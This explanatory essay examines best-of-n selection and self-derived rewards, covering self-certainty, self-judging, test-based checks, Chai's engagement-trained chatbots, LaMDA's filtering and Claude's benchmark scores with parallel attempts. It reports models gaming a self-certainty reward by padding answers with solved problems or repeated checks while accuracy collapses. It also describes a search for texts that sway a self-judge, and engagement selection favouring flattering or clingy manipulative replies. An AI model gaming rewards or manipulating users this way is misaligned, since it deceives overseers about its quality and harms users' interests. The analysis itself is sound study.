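Whether a reward model beats methods that don't use one depends on how well it suits the task. On GSM8K, the step-scoring model was about four points better than any method without a reward model. On code, both reward models did worse than voting, and the smaller one's score fell from 42.0% at n = 8 to 39.6% at n = 64.

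Universal self-consistency also became less accurate with larger pools, falling from 87.3% at n = 8 to 85.7% at n = 64 on GSM8K. Kang and colleagues left out two of its results because more than 20% of the data did not fit in the model's context window.

Self-certainty is more useful where voting doesn't help. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, every candidate is different, so a vote would be no better than picking at random.

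| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature zero | 19.1% | 52.1% |
| Universal self-consistency, n = 8 | 19.0% | 54.5% |
| Self-certainty, n = 8 | 21.2% | 54.7% |
| Self-certainty, n = 64 | 21.9% | 55.4% |

The gains are modest, at about three points for 64 times as many samples. Letting the larger model choose among its own programs worked nearly as well as selecting by self-certainty, but the smaller model gained nothing from choosing among its own. The paper calls the task open-ended because the answers have no fixed form, but hidden tests still decide whether each program is right. The result therefore does not show that selecting by self-certainty would find the more helpful or kinder of two replies.

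### Confident mistakes

Self-certainty measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. This is related to correctness because when a solution has gone wrong, there is often no clear next step. But a solution based on a misreading can also be predictable. After the $12.50 solution treats the prices as a geometric series, the remaining steps follow a standard formula and are easy to predict.

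Familiar phrasing can also raise the score. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) argues that when an agent carries out a task over many actions, high confidence in the next word may reflect general habits of language instead of progress toward the goal. For example, an agent that politely announces its next action produces very predictable text, whether or not the action makes sense.

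Scores also shouldn't be compared between prompts. On the MATH dataset, average self-certainty fell as problems became harder, for right and wrong answers alike.

### When self-certainty becomes the training goal

If more certain answers are more often right, training a model to be more certain might make it more accurate. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called Intuitor. It uses self-certainty as the only reward in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

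Training with Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 61.2% on a 500-problem test from MATH. Training with the correct answers raised it to 82.6% and 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, which was unlike the training problems, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the correct answers did not improve it.

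However, the result depended on how the training used the score. When the researchers trained the model to maximize self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Another version kept GRPO but took the scores from a fixed copy of the original model. Around step 100, the model being trained began to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This text was easy to predict, so it raised the average score, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues found that training was stable when the scores came from the current version of the model, and concluded that this prevented exploitation.

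Later work shows that it only delays the problem. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor for longer on Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero with a Llama model.

Lu and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to averaging. A response's average score can rise because its easy passages become more predictable, while the difficult ones stay uncertain. Consistent with this, the spread of token scores within responses grew during training. To test this more directly, they ranked each response's tokens by certainty and based the reward on only one part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave quick gains followed by a steep decline, whereas using the least certain tenth preserved more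 of the early improvement, and accuracy ended at about 60%.

In one late response, the model repeatedly listed and checked divisors of 284 but left out 142, even though it had already calculated that 284/2 = 142. The final model's self-certainty for this problem was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the most accurate version.

The proposed remedy makes it harder for a response to win on easy passages alone. It sorts each response's token scores, divides them into ten parts, and compares two responses part by part. One response beats the other only if it is ahead in at least eight parts, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three-quarters of the others in its group. In one comparison, accuracy with this method fell from 73.4% at its peak to 72.7% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 69.7% to 62.7%.

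He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a more general explanation. They argue that every reward a model derives from its own outputs strengthens the preferences it started with. The mathematics is simplest when the reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for all others. If that answer has probability p, fully optimizing the usual RLHF objective changes it to

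p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In an experiment with an entropy-based reward, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. Whether its most probable answer was correct changed in only three cases.

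In a comparison of five such rewards, self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When it collapsed depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness, which may help explain why some runs last much longer than others.

Collapse can shorten responses as well as lengthen them. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), training on certainty shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2. A model can make its text more predictable by adding extra solved problems, repeating checks or giving very short answers.

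Best-of-n has some protection against repetitive, predictable responses because it can make such a response at most n times as likely, while reinforcement learning can keep increasing its probability with every update.

### The model as its own judge

Another option is to ask the language model whether a response is good. The score is the probability of "yes" as the next token, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) describes a multiple-choice version, which labels the candidates with letters and adds "None of the above". The model still has to select a real candidate, but a high probability for "None of the above" is a warning that the whole pool may be bad. Ordinary best-of-n does not provide this warning.

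Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, because the judge can check the steps of a finished solution. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge built on the same base model as the language model being trained supplied the reward for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the 500-problem MATH test rose from 72.2% to 75.5%, compared with 72.8% for random rewards and 76.9% for rewards based on the correct answers. The judge's verdicts therefore contained information about correctness, although the experiment used them for training, not selection.

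A judge can fail to pick correct answers even when the pool contains them. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), Qwen3-Next's candidate pools for mathematics problems contained a correct answer more often than its direct answer was correct, but the judge's choices were no more accurate than the direct answers. The paper also reports that judging sometimes failed and the system submitted nothing. Returning any completed candidate in those cases recovered 61 coding submissions.

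A model that judges its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Its verdicts can also depend on irrelevant wording. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) describes a search for introductory texts that change the judge's scores as much as possible while the responses stay the same.

### Tests and other hard checks

For some tasks, a program can check a candidate without using a language model. A compiler rejects invalid code, a test compares a program's output with the expected one, and a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. He and colleagues point out that such checks do not become less reliable as the language model improves.

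A hard check can also pick out a rare right answer. If 10% of a model's answers are right and a checker recognizes them perfectly, best-of-50 succeeds 99.5% of the time. A majority vote would probably fail if some wrong answer were more common.

Most checks are incomplete, so teams combine them with other signals. *StarOR* (2026) reports results on OptMATH, where a model turns a description of an optimization problem into a program that solves it. The selector discards programs that don't run and takes the most common result among the rest. Accuracy rose from 12.45% with two candidates to 24.90% with 32. The candidates ran in parallel, so average time per problem rose only from 37 to 104 seconds, but token use rose more than sixteenfold.

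When no tests exist, the language model can write them. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a system that generates several tests for each candidate program, runs every program on all the tests and selects the one that passes the most. With 16 candidates and four tests for each, this takes 1,024 runs. The tests must be correct and must separate good programs from bad ones. If the model misreads the task in the same way when writing the programs and the tests, a wrong program can pass every test.

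### What these signals say about human preferences

Agreement and certainty come from the reference model, so they can only strengthen preferences it already has. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and asks for an honest opinion, and 75% of the model's replies flatter the user while 25% point out the problems. If a selector groups the replies by verdict and returns one from the larger group, sampling 16 candidates raises the chance of flattery from 75% to more than 97%. A self-judge might prefer the honest reply, but only if the model is better at judging replies than at writing them.

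These signals can still be useful for alignment. Most chat models have already been trained on human preferences, so their usual answers reflect some of what people want. Even a model without such training has seen many examples of helpful writing. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on self-certainty, its win rate on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 29.2% to 40.1%. The training used no preference labels, so the model must already have had the ability. The same training did not improve a base version of Llama 3.2 that could solve almost none of the problems.

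Hard checks add outside information, but only about requirements that someone has written down. A program can pass every test and still not solve the user's problem. A reward model also makes errors, but it learns from people's choices between responses, and people can prefer replies that the language model rarely gives.

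## Chai's chatbots, Claude and best-of-n in deployed systems

A reward model can also learn from how people use a product, without anyone asking them to compare responses. Chai Research runs an app in which people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behavior and used best-of-n to choose replies in the live app. The models are long out of date, but the paper measures the effect of selection on real users instead of paid judges.

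### How engagement became a label

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland.

Paying people to rank replies would have been slow and expensive, so Chai used its own records. The dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each reply, it recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and any star rating. Irvine and colleagues turned these records into three kinds of label:

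| Label | A reply counts as good if |
|---|---|
| Continuation | the user sent at least K more messages |
| Retry | the user did not ask for another version |
| Rating | the user gave it at least a set number of stars, out of four |

They began with K = 1, which means that the user answered at all, and later found that K = 2 worked better.

The reward model was a version of GPT-2 with a small added layer. Its input was the last 256 tokens of the conversation, including the new reply, and it estimated the probability that the reply would earn a good label. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model, it was trained on single replies instead of pairs, so each label also reflected factors unrelated to the reply. For example, a user may stop because their train has arrived, or a talkative user may keep writing whatever the chatbot answers.

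Best-of-n only compares replies to the same user at the same moment, which reduces the effect of some users being more talkative than others. Random interruptions average out with enough data. Between 62,000 and 24 million training examples, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only about five.

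### Choosing among four replies

Chai used best-of-4 to answer every user message. The smallest reward model had 124 million parameters, about 2% of the chatbot's size, so most of the extra computation came from generating the additional replies.

More candidates worked better, making conversations 6.9% longer with n = 8 and 13.6% longer with n = 16 than with n = 4. Chai still kept n = 4, because each doubling of n doubled the cost of running the chatbot and Irvine and colleagues were concerned about slower replies. Adding an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and a delay of two seconds shortened them by 6.1%. By those figures, the gain from n = 16 would outweigh about four seconds of extra waiting, so cost was probably the stronger reason to keep n = 4.

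### The tests on users

To measure the effect of a reward model, Chai randomly assigned users to talk with either the plain chatbot or the same chatbot with replies selected by the reward model. The team tracked both groups for 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions, and compared the average number of messages users sent per conversation. The app and its users changed over the year, so only groups from the same test are comparable.

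A reward model trained on 12 million continuation labels made conversations 50.9% longer, while one trained on the same number of retry labels made them 20.6% longer. The paper's abstract gives an increase of up to 70%. That figure may come from combining the 50.9% gain with the further 13.6% from n = 16, which would give about 71%, but the paper reports no test of that combination.

Using the smallest reward model to select responses lengthened conversations by about 37%, while replacing Chai's version of GPT-J with Pygmalion, a version that other developers had fine-tuned, lengthened them by about 17%. When Chai did both, the gains roughly added up, even though the reward model had been trained on conversations with Chai's own chatbots.

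In a longer test, Chai followed groups of new users for 30 days and measured retention, the share of each group that used the chatbot on day 30. All figures are changes relative to a group whose chatbot used no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
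| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention gains are relative, so if 10 of every 100 users in the plain group were still active on day 30, about 13 of every 100 users in the group with the best reward model would be.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real, while the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance. Conversation length was therefore an imperfect proxy even for Chai's own commercial goal, and a company that ran only the 12-hour tests would have picked the reward model that improved retention least.

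### What continued use leaves out

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer with a chatbot, and come back to it, because they enjoy it. That is often true, but someone who struggles to stop produces the same data as someone who is enjoying the conversation.

The continuation label also tends to penalize replies that let a user leave. Suppose a user writes that it is late and they should sleep. One candidate wishes them good night, and another says that it has a secret to tell them first. The first reply usually ends the conversation, so under the K = 2 rule most replies like it in the training data count as bad. The reward model correctly learns from these labels to score the second reply higher. The example is invented, and the paper does not measure how often selection favored replies like the second.

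With four candidates, best-of-n can make any reply at most four times as likely, but this effect adds up over a conversation. If the plain chatbot produces a manipulative reply once in 1,000 messages, a user who exchanges 50 messages has a 5% chance of seeing at least one. At four times the rate, the chance is 18%. Each selected reply also becomes part of the text the chatbot uses to write its next candidates, so a clingy reply makes further clingy replies more likely.

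Star ratings are a more direct measure of what users think. A reward model trained to predict whether a rating would be at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%. With a threshold of three stars the increase was 9.8%, and with four stars there was almost no effect. About 84% of ratings were four stars, which left little to learn from. But this test also measured conversation length, so it can't show whether users liked the selected replies more.

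Chai's system worked by the usual technical standard, because selection moved the chatbot toward what the reward model measured, and the measured behavior changed in real users. But the reward model measured continued use, which is in the company's interest and only sometimes in the user's, and best-of-n sampling cannot correct for that difference.

### LaMDA's filter and ranking

A year earlier, Google had aimed to make replies interesting, and explicitly treated this as separate from getting users to continue the conversation. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged whether a reply was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, whatever the user did next.

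LaMDA also handled harm separately from quality. The same model wrote the candidates and then predicted how crowdworkers would rate each one. The program first removed every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is a predicted probability, and returned the top one.

The table shows how this works for three invented candidates and a safety threshold of 0.9.

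| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.55 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.30 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 3.85 |

A has the highest quality score, but the filter removes it, so the user sees C. If the program had added the safety probability to the quality score instead, the user would have seen A, because its high quality score would have made up for its low safety probability.

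The formula includes specificity and interest because selecting only for sensible replies would favor dull ones. Thoppilan and colleagues cite a trivial program that answers "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement. Human judges found 70% of its replies sensible.

The same model generated and scored the candidates. It had already processed the conversation and the candidate, so each rating took only a few more tokens. Safety and quality improved considerably over the pretrained model, but Google also used the ratings to pick 800,000 dialogue turns for further fine-tuning, and the main results do not separate the effect of selecting responses from the effect of this fine-tuning.

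Thoppilan and colleagues present LaMDA as a recipe for future products. They acknowledge that their safety labels apply to individual replies and miss harms that develop slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the system. A filter like theirs could have removed abusive replies from Chai's app but would probably have let the bedtime secret through.

### Claude's parallel attempts on benchmarks

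Anthropic's published uses of best-of-n selection are on benchmarks. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) introduced a reasoning mode for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported an experiment with parallel attempts. The model scored 84.8% on GPQA using the compute of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Accuracy kept improving with more samples after majority voting had stopped helping.

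Each attempt could use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, so one question could use more than 16 million tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, the price of the next Sonnet model, each question would cost about $246. The actual cost was probably lower, because the model often stops before reaching the limit. Anthropic said that the released model did not offer this kind of parallel selection.

Other developers also reported scores from many attempts. According to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, the 84.6% that xAI reported for Grok 3 beta on GPQA came from a majority vote over 64 attempts. Grok's score is almost equal to Claude's, but neither measures how often the model would answer correctly in a single attempt. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, Claude scored 80.0% even with parallel attempts, behind OpenAI's o1 at 83.3% and o3-mini at 87.3%.

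The clearest comparisons come from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix 500 real problems in existing software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives scores with and without selection for two models, and Anthropic published the same comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later.

| Model | Without selection | With selection | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
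| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 21% |

For Sonnet 4.5, the gain is 24 more problems solved out of 500. Sonnet 4 with selection scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without it, so in this case extra attempts raised the score more than moving to the next model did.

Claude made several attempts at a repair, and a program discarded those that broke the software's existing tests. An internal scoring model then chose among the rest. The existing tests check that old features still work, so a repair that changed nothing would pass them, and the scoring model still had to identify which repairs fixed the problem. Anthropic did not publish a score for picking at random among the attempts that passed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the tests and how much from the scoring model. The announcements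 also omit the number of attempts, so readers can't weigh the gain against the computation it required.

Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the presentation of such scores arguably misleading, because they come from a version of the model that users could not access. The criticism is fair for readers who compare only the highest scores, but Anthropic published scores both with and without selection, so readers can see its effect.

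The main text of Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 mentions neither parallel attempts nor a scoring model. This is weak evidence about current practice, because the 2025 announcements described their procedure in methodology notes.

### What is known about everyday assistants

Chai's paper documents selection in a product, and Anthropic's 2025 announcements document its use for a reported score. The most expensive modes of commercial assistants are harder to classify. In August 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5 pro as using parallel computation when it answers, and Google described Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as exploring many ideas at once and sometimes combining them. The word "parallel" doesn't specify how a system arrives at its answer. The system could use best-of-n, choosing one finished attempt with a scoring model, or it could instead take a vote or write a new answer that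 draws on several attempts.

Some systems run work in parallel without choosing among attempts. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article, lists parallel subagents among the features of Claude Fable 5. Subagents are usually copies of a model that each do a different part of a job, so the system needs all of their results. A high price doesn't necessarily mean that a system uses best-of-n either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that costs twice as much per token and generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly.

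Anthropic does describe one kind of selection in Fable 5. Classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Like LaMDA's filter, this routing is a safety check separate from any judgment of quality, but it selects which model answers instead of selecting among finished answers.

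None of this shows whether an everyday assistant samples several complete replies to an ordinary request and picks one. Users can't easily tell, because they see only one reply and parallel sampling may add little delay. Text that appears immediately, word by word, is a clue that the assistant isn't choosing among complete replies, since a program that scores them can't show any of the chosen one until it has finished them all. But many assistants now reason before they answer, and they could select among hidden lines of reasoning during that pause.

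### When a company would choose best-of-n

The strongest practical reason for a company to use best-of-n is that it can't train the model it depends on. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that buys an in-car assistant from another company and wants to adapt it with feedback from drivers. The manufacturer can send prompts and receive responses but has no access to the weights. It can still train a reward model on the feedback and use it to choose among the responses. If the manufacturer later changes supplier, the reward model may remain useful, as Chai's did with Pygmalion, but the manufacturer should test it again on the new model's responses.

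The price of access affects this choice. Suppose each request contains 2,000 tokens of instructions and conversation and gets a 100-token reply. At Anthropic's 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, one reply costs 0.75 cents. Generating eight replies through separate requests costs 6 cents, 80% of which goes to processing the same prompt eight times. For a million questions, the cost rises from $7,500 to $60,000. Selection would be much cheaper with a supplier that returns several replies to one prompt or charges less for repeated text.

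Best-of-n also suits a company that can train its model but doesn't yet know whether its reward model works well. Irvine and colleagues chose it for this reason, as a quick first step before reinforcement learning. Once the reward model is known to work well and traffic is heavy, training on selected responses usually becomes cheaper than best-of-n.

Selection is easiest to justify for rare, valuable tasks such as repairing software, where avoiding a wrong answer is worth several extra attempts and tests can remove some bad candidates before a reward model scores them. A driver asking for the nearest charging station gains much less from eight candidates and is less willing to wait for them.
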